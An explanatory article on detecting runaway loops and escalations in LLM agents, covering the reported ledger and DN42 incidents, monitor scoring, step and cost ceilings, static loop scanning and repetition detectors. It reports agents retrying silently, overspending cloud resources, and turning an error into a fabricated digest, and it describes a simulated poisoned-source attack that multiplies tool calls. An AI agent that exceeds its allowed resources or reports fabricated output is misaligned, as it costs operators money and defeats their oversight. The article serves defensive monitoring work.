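# Detecting runaway behaviour in LLM agents whose actions remain well-formed

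## What runaway behaviour is and why no error appears

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts through other software. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it judges the task finished. Companies use such agents to write code, reconcile accounts and manage cloud computers, often with nobody watching. Runaway behaviour is a loop or an escalation that nothing within the agent's run will stop in time. The agent may read one record thousands of times, or it may start more machines in each round than in the round before. Every action can be valid, so the error messages that programmers normally rely on never appear.

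Methods for catching such runs come from several fields. Some developers set fixed limits on steps or spending. Others search the record of actions for repetition, borrow statistical methods from factory quality control, or have a second model judge whether the work is advancing. Safety engineering contributes the idea of a protective system that operates independently of what it protects.

### The agent cycle and its error signals

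Suppose an accountant asks an agent to reconcile a ledger, which means making two sets of entries agree. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model this request and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "read record" and a record number. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and sends it all back so the model can choose what to do next. A run is everything the agent does from the request to the stop, and its trajectory is the call-by-call record of that run.

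A loop in an ordinary program ends on a condition the programmer wrote, whereas an agent's loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so stopping depends on the model's judgement. A developer can search the harness's code for unbounded loops before the agent runs, but the code does not show which calls the model will choose.

The standard software errors each concern a single call. A tool raises an exception, which interrupts the program's normal flow, a server refuses a call because the arguments have the wrong form or the caller lacks permission, or no answer arrives within the allowed time and the harness records a timeout. A tool checks the form of the arguments, the caller's permission and whether the operation completed, but not whether the call was worth making. When an agent reads the same record for the four-hundredth time, the call passes the same checks as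 the first. An action that passes these checks is well-formed, and a run made up entirely of well-formed actions can still achieve nothing or do harm.

Even a genuine error may not stop a run. Many harnesses catch the exception and return its text to the model as the result of the call. They do this because a capable model can often correct a mistyped argument and carry on, and few operators want to be alerted at night to every such mistake. But if the model responds by trying again with well-formed calls, an operator who watches only for failed runs won't see that anything went wrong.

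### A loop and an escalation

An agent is in a loop when it repeats the same or equivalent actions without making progress. Mandiant, Google's security firm, first reported a costly example in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent, with no attacker involved, made more than 15,000 high-cost calls in under an hour, generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

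*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the run began. A financial-services provider had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, with direct read and write access to the billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (a database's marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. It then tried one correction after another, making a new burst of paid calls each time. Churchill, whose firm runs its own agents, credits these details to the Mandiant report, but Help Net Security's summary does not mention the null value. If the details are right, an error did occur in this run, at the formatting tool. The agent treated the failure as a reason to try again, so the problem reached the company as a bill and a set of disrupted transactions.

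Escalation is growth in the size, number or reach of an agent's effects from one round to the next, where an effect is any change the agent makes outside itself. The best-known case involved DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise with the routing technology of the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account that introduced itself as a friendly AI agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could connect and build an index of the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), published four days later, was the first detailed report. The agent had been starting machines on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. Its operator shut it down after about 24 hours and faced an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

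Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, lists five servers with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory each, for work that a rented server at $5 to $10 a month could have done. Most of the bill, however, came from repeated deployments. According to Cross, the agent met errors while deploying its infrastructure and handled them by retrying, so they did not surface as failures. Each retry submitted the same template again to the AWS service that builds machines from such files, and left another set of servers and load balancers running beside the earlier ones.

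Cross credits this detail to the operator's own account but wrongly identifies the operator as Lan Tian, who describes the operator as someone else. The evidence for the retry story is therefore weaker than the evidence for the bill. Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, also notes that the public record does not show whether any cost alert was in place. According to Lan Tian, a series of credit card charges finally drew attention.

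The DN42 run also shows that loops and escalations can overlap. The agent sent the same template repeatedly, and the number of machines in the cloud account grew because nothing removed those left by earlier attempts. The ledger agent's repeated calls cost money at a high but perhaps steady rate, whereas each extra set of servers raises the hourly charge for as long as it runs. A monitor, a process that watches a run and computes a signal from it, could have caught the DN42 agent by detecting either the repeated calls or the growing number of machines, but not every run will show both.

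The available figure on how common such episodes are comes from Cognizant (2026), which has an interest in the result because it sells a platform for making AI costs predictable. Cognizant surveyed 250 senior managers of technology spending. It reports that 97% of their organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, 36% with a material effect on budget or operations, and that only 32% had an automatic breaker for loops and retries.

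### Failures behind green checks

In both cases, the run was discovered within a day because of its cost. A failure that costs little can stay hidden much longer. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied one personal-assistant agent system over eight weeks of continuous use. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks on rules and configuration. Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing, or had already failed, while every automatic indicator stayed green. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% were found when a person noticed something wrong in the system's output.

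Wu's case histories show how an error can fail to reach a human. In one, a function searched three locations for a file that the deployment process had put in a fourth. The function fell back to a cruder mode and ran that way for five days. It logged the change, but nobody read the log entry, and the unit tests passed because their author had arranged the test files on the same wrong assumption. In another incident, a server refused a request, and a logging fault saved the text of the refusal among the system's source material. The model wrote that text up as an industry analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for this behaviour, in which an error turns into fluent but false output that is harder to notice than no output.

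The 70% figure has several limitations. Wu included an incident only if it had a silent phase, which excluded failures that a test caught at once and partly explains why the tests did so poorly. The study covered only one system, and Wu and an AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents themselves, without independent annotators. Failures that are still silent are also missing. Most of the incidents Wu describes are broken jobs and bad outputs rather than runaway agents, but the mechanism carries over. Even in a system with thousands of checks, an error signal can exist somewhere and never reach anyone who could act on it.

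When Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents, the rule checks had prevented none of them in advance, though they blocked a recurrence in 87% of cases. A check written after a failure is good at recognising that failure. Wu also found 67 checks that had been executing empty text for months, so they always passed. If a monitor never raises an alarm, the agent may be healthy or the monitor may not be working, and the only way to tell is to cause a failure on purpose and see whether the monitor detects it.

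### How to score a monitor

A monitor needs a stopping rule, the condition on its signal at which a run should halt, pause or be handed to a person. Developers usually set the rule by starting from a baseline, the range of the signal in healthy runs. The rule can fail by raising an alarm on a healthy run (a false alarm) or by raising none on a runaway run (a miss).

In a hypothetical example, a monitor gives a suspicion score to each of seven runs whose true state is known. The three runaway runs score 9, 6 and 3, and the four healthy ones score 7, 4, 2 and 1. No alarm threshold separates the two groups completely. With an alarm at 5 or above, the monitor catches the runaway runs at 9 and 6, misses the one at 3, and raises a false alarm on the healthy run at 7. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all three runaway runs but adds a false alarm on the healthy run at 4.

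Published comparisons of detectors on silent failures often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on where the limit is set. AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad run above a random good one. The example has three bad runs and four good ones, which make 12 pairs. The bad run with a score of 9 is above all four good runs, the one with 6 is above three, and the one with 3 is above two. The bad run therefore scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A perfect monitor reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

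A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because runaway runs are normally rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are runaways, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 990 healthy runs. The operator then receives about 50 false alarms along with the 9 real ones. Operators who get more than five false alarms for each real one tend to start ignoring alarms.

AUROC also does not measure detection delay, which is the number of steps, or the time, between the start of the runaway behaviour and the alarm. If a run goes wrong at step 30 and the alarm comes at step 42, the delay is 12 steps. A monitor that scores only finished runs can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless for stopping runaway behaviour, since a runaway run may never finish.

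### Two invented runs of a ledger agent

Real cases are poor material for comparing methods because the public accounts leave out most of the trajectory. Two invented runs of one ledger agent can replace them, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Unlike the two real cases, these runs contain no errors, not even an absorbed one at the start.

In Run A, the agent makes 20 useful calls and then enters a loop. The runaway behaviour starts at call 21, when the agent begins alternating between reading a record and formatting that same record. Each tool returns the same valid reply every time, and nothing in the ledger changes after that, however long the run lasts.

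Run B is an escalation. In each round, the agent looks for discrepancies and writes a correction for each one it finds. Healthy runs average 2 writes per round, with a standard deviation of 1. Run B makes 2 writes in each of its first five rounds. Then its corrections begin to create new discrepancies, as when an entry changed in one account no longer matches its counterpart in another. Every two corrections create about three new discrepancies, so each round has about 1.5 times as many writes as the last.

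| Round | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes in the round | 2 each | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 |
| Writes so far | 10 | 13 | 18 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 73 | 107 |

The count includes only writes, each of which is one call, and it reaches 107 after round 12. No two calls are the same, because each corrects a different entry, and the ledger accepts them all. The runaway behaviour starts in round 6, although that round's 3 writes would be ordinary in a healthy run. A late alarm does more harm here than in run A. An alarm at the end of round 8 comes after 15 runaway writes, while one at the end of round 12 comes after 97, which somebody then has to find and reverse.

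## Fixed ceilings on steps, time and money

The simplest stopping rule halts the run when a count reaches a fixed number. The harness can count steps, seconds, dollars or tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers charge. The ceiling does not depend on what the agent is doing, so a developer can set one without knowing what a runaway run will look like. The same counter ends both the loop in run A and the escalation in run B. The theoretical case for ceilings comes from work on which guarantees about a running program a monitor can enforce.

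### Why "the run will finish" needs a number

An operator would like every run to finish. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, and gives termination as an example. Whatever has happened so far in a run, some continuation would still satisfy the property. An agent that has read the same record 400 times, or 40,000 times, may still stop after the next reading, so no finite log can prove that the run will never finish.

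In the technical sense, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable step and nothing later can undo it. "The agent never deletes a ledger entry" is a safety property because the first deletion permanently violates it.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. The monitor evaluates one execution at a time and has no access to future steps. It must reject an execution that breaks the rule now, even if later steps would have corrected the violation, and it must do so after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any rule enforceable this way is a safety property. In one of his examples, the rule that no user waits forever for a resource is not a safety property,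 since access might always come later, but it becomes one with a maximum waiting time. Similarly, a monitor cannot enforce "the run will finish" for an agent, but it can enforce "the run makes at most 100 calls" by refusing the 101st.

Schneider also points out that a monitor can block a program's next step but cannot stop time, so it can enforce a limit in steps but not one in seconds. Under a ten-minute limit, the harness starts no new calls after ten minutes, but a call already in progress may run over. A spending limit is similarly hard to enforce, because the price of a model call depends on the length of the reply, which is known only afterwards. To keep a run under $5, the harness has to calculate the most the next call could cost and block it if less than that remains.

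A ceiling ensures that the run ends, but not that the task is complete. It is also stricter than requiring a run to finish eventually, since a limit of 100 calls forbids a run that would have finished on call 101. Schneider recognised this drawback of substituting a stronger rule, and gave the extreme case of a policy that prevents every violation by permitting no execution at all, which leaves the system unusable. Several ceilings can operate together, because monitors working in tandem enforce all their rules. The run stops at whichever limit it reaches first.

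### Limits in agent frameworks

Many developers build agents on frameworks, software libraries that supply much of the harness. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) lists the limits that the main frameworks offer. LangChain and CrewAI cap the number of iterations, OpenAI's Agents SDK caps the number of turns, LangGraph has a recursion limit on its workflows, and AutoGen lets developers specify termination conditions. OpenAI's SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its limit, so ordinary error handling can detect a loop that would otherwise be silent.

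These settings do not all count the same thing. A turn normally includes one reply from the model, and one reply may request several tool calls, so a limit of 10 turns can allow more than 10 calls.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives an example agent loop with a default limit of 50 steps and an optional token budget. In each round, the harness checks whether the result passes verification, whether the agent has stopped making progress and whether the budget has run out. If none of these checks ends the run, it stops at 50 steps. Roitman's example sets the limit at 20 for a sub-agent that repairs a single software issue. The harness records which condition ended the run and passes every unsuccessful run to a person, so that a run stopped by the limit is not mistaken for a finished one. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) likewise recommends that developers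 name every way a loop can end and never count an error as success. It warns that a loop without limits may keep working on a problem without progress until the money runs out, or take several consequential actions before anyone notices.

In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), two agents work on an answer over several rounds, and after each round the harness runs a series of stopping checks in a fixed order, starting with those that need little computation. The last check is an unconditional ceiling that no setting can switch off. The proof that the loop terminates depends on this ceiling, because the other checks may end most runs sooner but cannot guarantee that every run ends.

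### Loops that no limit covers

A framework's limit helps only if it applies to the loop that runs away. Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), to find loops that no effective limit covers. It examines an agent's source code before the agent runs and does not monitor the run itself.

The motivating example comes from a software project called bisheng. One of its functions sends a conversation to a model and checks a status code on the reply. If the code indicates a web search request, the function adds the request and a response to the conversation, then sends the longer conversation back. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool request. The function does have a break statement, but it exits only an inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in a single reply. Nothing limits the number of rounds or the elapsed time, and each search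 lengthens the conversation, which raises the cost of the next round.

IAL-Scan begins by translating the code into a common representation. The same repetition can appear in one framework as an ordinary loop statement, in another as a link between two stages of a workflow, and elsewhere as one agent handing work to another. The translation reduces all of them to a few kinds of fact:

- a controller, which decides whether to go round again
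- an invocation, such as a call to a model or tool
- a state update, such as an addition to the conversation
- an exit from the loop
- a bound, such as a maximum number of turns

IAL-Scan then connects the relevant facts in a loop dependence graph, whose arrows show which parts of the program can lead to which others. A loop appears as a group of items in which the arrows lead from each item to every other. IAL-Scan keeps a loop for further study if a request to the agent can reach it and each round can repeat a costly operation or enlarge the stored state. It discards harmless loops, such as those that page through a list of results.

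The remaining test is whether a bound covers the whole feedback path. Suppose one agent drafts a report in at most 10 turns, another evaluates it, and each rejection sends the report back for redrafting. The 10-turn limit ends each draft, but nothing limits the number of drafts, so IAL-Scan treats the outer loop as unbounded. It also doesn't count an exit as a bound if the exit depends on the model's output, which is why it flags the bisheng function.

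Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 repositories of agent software. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model filtered to 74 reports. The researchers inspected each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The largest groups were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). One confirmed failure was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a blueprint for developers. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for real output and tries again, with no cap on attempts. In the six rejected reports, the loop had an effective limit, but in a form that the analysis did not recognise.

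The 47 projects make up less than 1% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven missed loops by checking the reports of two other methods, and in two repeat runs of the analysis, the filter kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The figures cover code that permits an endless loop and do not measure how often one occurs in use. IAL-Scan can find a missing ceiling, but it cannot determine from the code how many steps a task should be allowed.

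### Choosing the number

A ceiling should stop the agent when another step is no longer worth its cost. A simple rule is to continue while p × V > c, where p is the chance that the next step completes the task, V is the value of the completed task and c is the cost of the step.

Suppose a reconciled ledger is worth $20 and each call costs $0.05. The next call is then worth making if its chance of completing the task exceeds 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.25%. The operator estimates that chance from 1,000 past runs. The figures below are invented.

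| Calls | Runs still going at the start | Runs completed in this stretch | Chance of completion per call | Expected gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.0% | $0.20 |
| 21 to 40 | 800 | 400 | 2.5% | $0.50 |
| 41 to 60 | 400 | 160 | 2.0% | $0.40 |
| 61 to 80 | 240 | 120 | 2.5% | $0.50 |
| 81 to 100 | 120 | 24 | 1.0% | $0.20 |
| 101 to 120 | 96 | 2 | 0.1% | $0.02 |

In calls 81 to 100, for example, 120 runs made up to 20 calls each, or about 2,400 calls, and 24 of those completed a task. Each call therefore had a 1% chance of completing a task, which gave it an expected value of $0.20 against a cost of $0.05. After call 100, the expected value falls to $0.02, less than the cost of the call, so the ceiling should be 100 calls.

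The cost of a step should include the harm it may do. If each call also had a 10% chance of making a wrong entry that cost $2 to reverse, the expected cost of a call would rise from $0.05 to $0.25, and the ceiling would drop to 80. The operator also needs records of runs that went past the proposed ceiling, because someone who has always stopped runs at call 100 cannot know how many would have finished at call 110.

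Taken literally, the rule would stop every run before it began, because the first call of a ledger task never completes it and p is therefore zero. Averaging over 20 calls hides this problem, but solving it requires counting the possible gains from later steps. *STARE* (2026), which concerns agents that answer questions about long videos, does this with a recursion. At each checkpoint, the agent's controller compares the expected loss from stopping now with the cost of the next step plus the expected loss from there on, assuming the best decision at each later checkpoint. In the ledger example, looking 20 calls ahead from call 101 gives a 2-in-96 chance of earning $20. That chance is worth about $0.42 and costs almost $1, so stopping at 100 still looks right unless many more runs would finish after those 20 calls.

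Looking ahead does not always change the decision. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) tested four weights for later steps in a simulation of an urgent task involving laboratory queries, with 200 random starting points. The results were nearly the same for all four weights, because no further action was worth taking after each laboratory query. The study left less urgent tasks to future work.

Even a well-chosen ceiling is a compromise between runs that should stop at different points. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) shows that when the value of another step varies with the state of the reasoning, the best stopping rule must also depend on that state. The 96 runs still going at call 101 may include some that are one call from success and others that are repeating themselves. A ceiling stops both kinds at the same call, so the calculated number is best only if the operator cannot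 tell them apart.

### Costs and calls that multiply

The example assumed that every call costs the same, but when an agent resends its growing conversation to the model, each call costs more than the last. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes this problem under "unbounded consumption". The security news outlet SC Media reported that unbounded consumption rose from tenth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications to sixth in 2026. In OWASP's example, the cost of a turn climbs from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. Each request stays within its own budget and triggers no limit, but the total across many sessions reaches hundreds of dollars.

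If the cost per turn rose linearly, a 100-turn session would cost about $25, but an operator who multiplied the price of the first turn by 100 would expect $0.10. The harness therefore needs a ceiling on the total cost of each run as well as on its steps, and the account needs a ceiling on the total cost of all runs.

The number of calls can multiply too. Forcepoint, a security company, simulated an attack on a research agent that follows up related topics. Each time the agent consulted a poisoned source, it received an inflated list of further topics to investigate. SC Media reported that without a call budget or recursion limit, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With both limits and a "circuit breaker" that halts a run when its tasks multiply excessively, it made one call and spent $0.02.

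This growth is fast. If every call returned five new topics, the agent would make 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 calls in the first five rounds, passing a total of 500 in the fifth. A recursion limit restricts the number of rounds, but an attacker can still increase the number of calls in each round by supplying a longer list. A call budget limits the total number of calls, however they arise.

Forcepoint's demonstration illustrates the danger but is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work. The figure of 500 was a cap chosen for the demonstration, so the unprotected agent could have gone further. The tool was simulated, and Forcepoint said it had not seen this attack in the real world. Because three safeguards operated together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. An agent that stops after one call has probably done little research, so a fair test would check whether the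 protected agent could finish a long, legitimate task.

### The two ledger runs under a ceiling of 100 calls

In run A, the harness refuses call 101. The agent made 20 useful calls before the loop began, so it has wasted 80, which comes to $4 if each call costs $0.05. In run B, counting only writes, the total is 73 after round 11, and the harness stops the agent after the 27th write of round 12. Of those 100 writes, 90 came after the runaway behaviour began, and somebody has to examine the ledger to find out which to reverse.

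A lower ceiling would reduce the damage. At 40 calls, run A would waste 20 calls and run B would make 30 runaway writes. But in the table of past runs, 400 were still going after call 40, and 306 of those finished by call 120. Raising the ceiling to 200 would spare more of the long healthy runs but would also let run B make 190 runaway writes. Run B's writes grow by half each round, so it would use up those extra 100 writes by round 14, only two rounds later.

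Ceilings can interrupt long healthy runs, and this serious objection grows as people give agents larger tasks. Roitman notes that a single run may last an hour and modify dozens of files, which a 50-step cap could easily interrupt. Developers can set separate ceilings for different kinds of task, or let a person extend a run that has reached its limit. Both require someone to judge how much work is reasonable, and a limit high enough for the longest healthy run gives the least protection against runaway runs.

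Ceilings also don't prevent harm that occurs before they are reached. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report ran up its $50,000 bill at roughly $3.30 a call, so a ceiling of 100 calls would have limited the bill to about $330. The same ceiling would have helped less in the DN42 run if, as Cross reports, each retry left another set of servers running. A few calls could then start a large, continuing expense, and a limit on the cloud account would give better protection. A ceiling on calls may also fail to stop an agent from deleting a database, because the deletion may take only one call.

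Run A is a better case for a ceiling because its calls don't change the ledger and cost little. But by call 24 the agent had already read and formatted the same record twice. The harness counted calls without comparing them, so the agent continued for another 76 calls.

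## Detecting repetition in the record of actions

A monitor that compares calls can catch the loop in run A within a few steps, instead of letting it run to the ceiling. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from AgentBench, a set of tests for agents, that repeating earlier content is the main reason agents exceed their task limits.

### Turning a call into a signature

A detector must recognise two calls as the same even when the agent writes them differently, for example with an extra space or with the arguments in another order. It therefore normalises each call by removing extra spaces and sorting the arguments. The result is the call's signature. Many detectors then hash the signature, converting it into a short string of fixed length. Identical signatures always give the same hash and different ones almost never do, so the detector can store and compare the hashes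 instead.

Normalisation can remove too little or too much. If each call carries a fresh timestamp and the monitor leaves it in, no two calls match. If the monitor strips out all numbers, a request for page 2 of a list matches the request for page 1, and an agent reading a long list seems stuck.

### Counting matches in a window

A monitor can count identical calls in a row. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) treats a call as a duplicate if it has the same tool name and arguments as the previous call. This rule needs almost no memory, but it never fires in run A because there is a formatting call between each reading and the next.

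A sliding window solves that problem by counting matches among the most recent calls, whatever comes between them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that runs in the terminal. Its harness hashes each call's name and arguments and keeps the last 20 hashes. When a hash appears three times, the harness skips the call and warns the model. If the repetition continues, it asks the user whether to allow the call. Bui added the rule after seeing agents repeatedly read the same non-existent file. The existing limits on iterations and consecutive reads took much longer to trigger.

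The window's length and the alarm threshold determine which loops the rule can catch. In a cycle of L calls, each call repeats every L steps, so three appearances take up 2L + 1 calls. A 20-call window therefore catches cycles of up to nine calls. The file *loop_detection.go*, from a version of the coding agent Crush, sets a window of 10 steps and raises an alarm when a signature appears more than five times. In a loop of two alternating calls, each appears exactly five times in any 10 steps, so the loop never triggers the alarm.

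### Adding the reply and the state of the environment

A call's name and arguments do not show whether repeating it was useful. A coding agent that runs the same tests after each edit would trigger Bui's rule on the third test run if all three fell within 20 calls. Adding the reply to the signature removes this false alarm when the test results change. In one setting that Chen and colleagues studied, 30% of repeated calls returned something new.

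The reply has drawbacks as evidence. It arrives only after the call has run, so the harness cannot use it to block a harmful repeat. A trivial difference, such as the number of seconds the tests took, makes two equivalent replies look different unless the monitor normalises replies as well. Some harmful loops also produce a new reply every time. If Cross's account of the DN42 run is right, the replies to the repeated template would probably have contained new server identifiers. A monitor comparing only names and arguments would have found a match, but requiring the replies to match too would have hidden it.

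Two documents for the personal assistant OpenClaw describe guards that differ in whether they compare the results of tool calls. The guard in *Tool-loop detection* compares only tool names and arguments. It adds a note for the model at the third identical call in a row and ends the turn at the twentieth. The guard in *loop detection*, for version 2026.5.7, stops the agent only if the tool, arguments and result are all identical three times. It operates only immediately after the harness has shortened the conversation and retried.

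A detector can also look for identical replies to different calls. *Module loop_detector* documents one such guard, which raises an alarm after five calls to the same tool with different arguments but the same result. This would catch an agent that guesses one file name after another and always receives "not found".

Some monitors also record the state of the environment, such as the contents of the ledger or the image on the screen. The personal assistant zeptoclaw keeps hashes of the last eight screens and raises an alert when three in a row are unchanged. An agent that clicks in different places to no effect will trigger this alert even though its actions differ. But an auditor's agent that reads 50 different records also leaves the ledger unchanged, so an unchanged state is only suspicious in tasks that should change something. An escalation changes the environment at almost every step,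 so this check doesn't detect it.

### Longer cycles and near-duplicates

A monitor can find a cycle of several steps by comparing the last L signatures with the L before them, for each plausible L. In run A, calls 23 and 24 match calls 21 and 22, so the comparison finds a match at call 24 with L = 2.

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* uses Sequitur, an algorithm that replaces each recurring pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol, then does the same to the shortened sequence. A routine of several steps eventually becomes one symbol, and the monitor can check whether that symbol repeats. The study also uses this representation to suggest custom tools, because a sequence that an agent often performs may be worth turning into a single command. A recurring sequence can therefore be efficient routine work rather than a loop.

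*CANDID* (2026) deals with this ambiguity in two stages, for agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. A rule first checks whether the agent's proposed action would extend a recent repetition or cycle. If it would, the model receives the task, a screenshot and the recent trajectory, and judges whether the agent is really in a loop or should change strategy. The harness intervenes only if the model finds that either is true.

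Exact matching misses repetition when an agent keeps rephrasing the same request. The successive corrections Churchill describes in the $50,000 run may well have differed in this way. A monitor can look for such near-duplicates by measuring text similarity, for example by dividing the number of distinct words two calls share by the number of distinct words across both.

Word overlap can rate two different actions as more similar than a repeated one. "Search unpaid March invoices" and "search March bills outstanding" are the same search but share only two of their six distinct words, a similarity of 0.33. "Write entry 4417 amount 50" and "write entry 4418 amount 50" are different corrections but share four of six, a similarity of 0.67. Any threshold low enough to catch the repeated search also flags the two legitimate corrections.

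*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* also tries a numerical version, which encodes each action as 36 numbers based partly on the tool's name and arguments and the length of the model's reasoning. It reports a loop when three consecutive stretches of the run lie within a set distance of one another. This method compares whole stretches of work, but someone still has to choose the distance.

Data from Chen and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate calls are a poor warning sign. They defined near-duplicates as calls to the same tool with different arguments, where either the arguments differed only slightly or the replies were identical. With the full history available, 76% of tasks contained at least one near-duplicate, and the odds of failure in those tasks were about two-thirds of the odds in the others. Successful agents often probe in small steps.

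### OpenHands, Gemini CLI and false alarms

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, combines several rules. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, its official documentation, the detector is on by default, examines everything since the user's last message and can halt the run in any of five situations:

- the same action produces the same result four times
- the same action produces an error three times
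- the agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress
- two different action-and-result pairs alternate for six cycles
- errors recur because the conversation no longer fits the model's input

The detector ignores timestamps and identifiers, but it compares the agent's stated thought as well as the tool and its arguments. It would therefore miss a repeated call if the agent reworded its reasoning each time.

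Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, checks calls more simply. koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, the source code of a detector modelled on it, describes the rule as five consecutive calls with the same name and arguments. The harness first sends the model a message telling it to step back, and stops the run only if it detects a loop again. An agent that reads a file, edits it and runs a test does not trigger the rule, because other calls come between the repeated ones. For the same reason, the rule would miss run A. The Gemini CLI code released by Google (2025) also looks for repeated chunks in the model's text and periodically has a model examine the conversation for loops, which might catch run A. The text check exempts blocks of program code, where repetition is normal.

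Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported false alarms from its loop detector. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a user says Cursor declared a loop while the agent was sensibly working round a problem clicking a button beyond the edge of the page. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the detector cut off a network address written in binary because the correct answer contained a long run of zeros. Cursor acknowledges in a reply in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* that the detector can fire wrongly during long tasks with many changes. These forum posts show that false alarms happen, but not how often.

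### Why a repeated state is not proof

A closed deterministic system will loop forever once it repeats a state, because nothing outside affects it and each state completely determines the next. If the state at step 24 is the same as at step 22, the state at step 25 must be the same as at step 23, and so on.

An agent rarely meets these conditions. A model's output is usually partly random, and other people and programs can change the ledger. The conversation is also part of the agent's state, and it grows with each call, so the model's input at call 24 differs from its input at call 22 even if every reply was the same.

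Chen and colleagues describe an agent that left a loop by itself while counting clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and received the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. It later marked the server, which broke the loop. A monitor that halted the agent at the third search would have prevented the recovery.

Polling is harder to distinguish from a loop. An agent waiting for a bank transfer may check its status many times and receive "pending" each time. Until the transfer's status changes, the call, the reply and the state of the account stay the same, as they would in a loop. Pagination is easier to distinguish because repeated requests for the next page return different records, so a signature that includes the reply will not match. *Tool-loop detection*, the documentation for another assistant, CoderClaw,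 describes a separate rule for known polling tools. The whole detector is off by default because strict settings can block legitimate repeats.

### How often agents repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues measured repetition with an exact definition. Let aₜ be the call at step t and oₜ the reply. The step's signature is xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ), where κ normalises spacing and argument order. A step is a looping action if its signature appeared earlier in the run. A looping run contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the percentage of looping runs.

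The main agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that require many tool calls. With its full history, the agent looped in 29.0% of runs. When the harness replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, as many harnesses do to save space, the loop rate rose to 57.3%.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 moments just before the agent chose its next action. The agent repeated its latest completed call in 3.3% of samples when the record of that call was in place, and in 48.8% when the record was deleted. Keeping the record didn't always prevent repetition. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, and summaries that explicitly listed past actions still gave loop rates of 52% to 63%. A monitor should keep its own copy of the trajectory,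 because the agent's copy may have lost the earlier calls.

These rates count any repetition, however brief, so stopping a run at its first repeat would be a poor rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, looped in 34.3% of 300 summarised runs (about 103), and 52% of those (about 54) went on to solve the task.

### Whether loops cause failure

Looping runs failed more often than loop-free runs in all six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared. In the summarised setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of its loop-free runs, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%.

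The gap does not show that loops cause the failures, because hard tasks are more likely to fail and also take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat itself. In the summarised Qwen3-8B runs, about 4% of the first five steps were looping actions, against 43% of steps 16 to 20. In runs with the full history, repeated calls that returned new information were associated with 2.0 times the odds of failure, compared with 1.6 times for exact loops. The calls that returned new information were not obviously wasted, so both kinds of repetition may simply be common in difficult runs.

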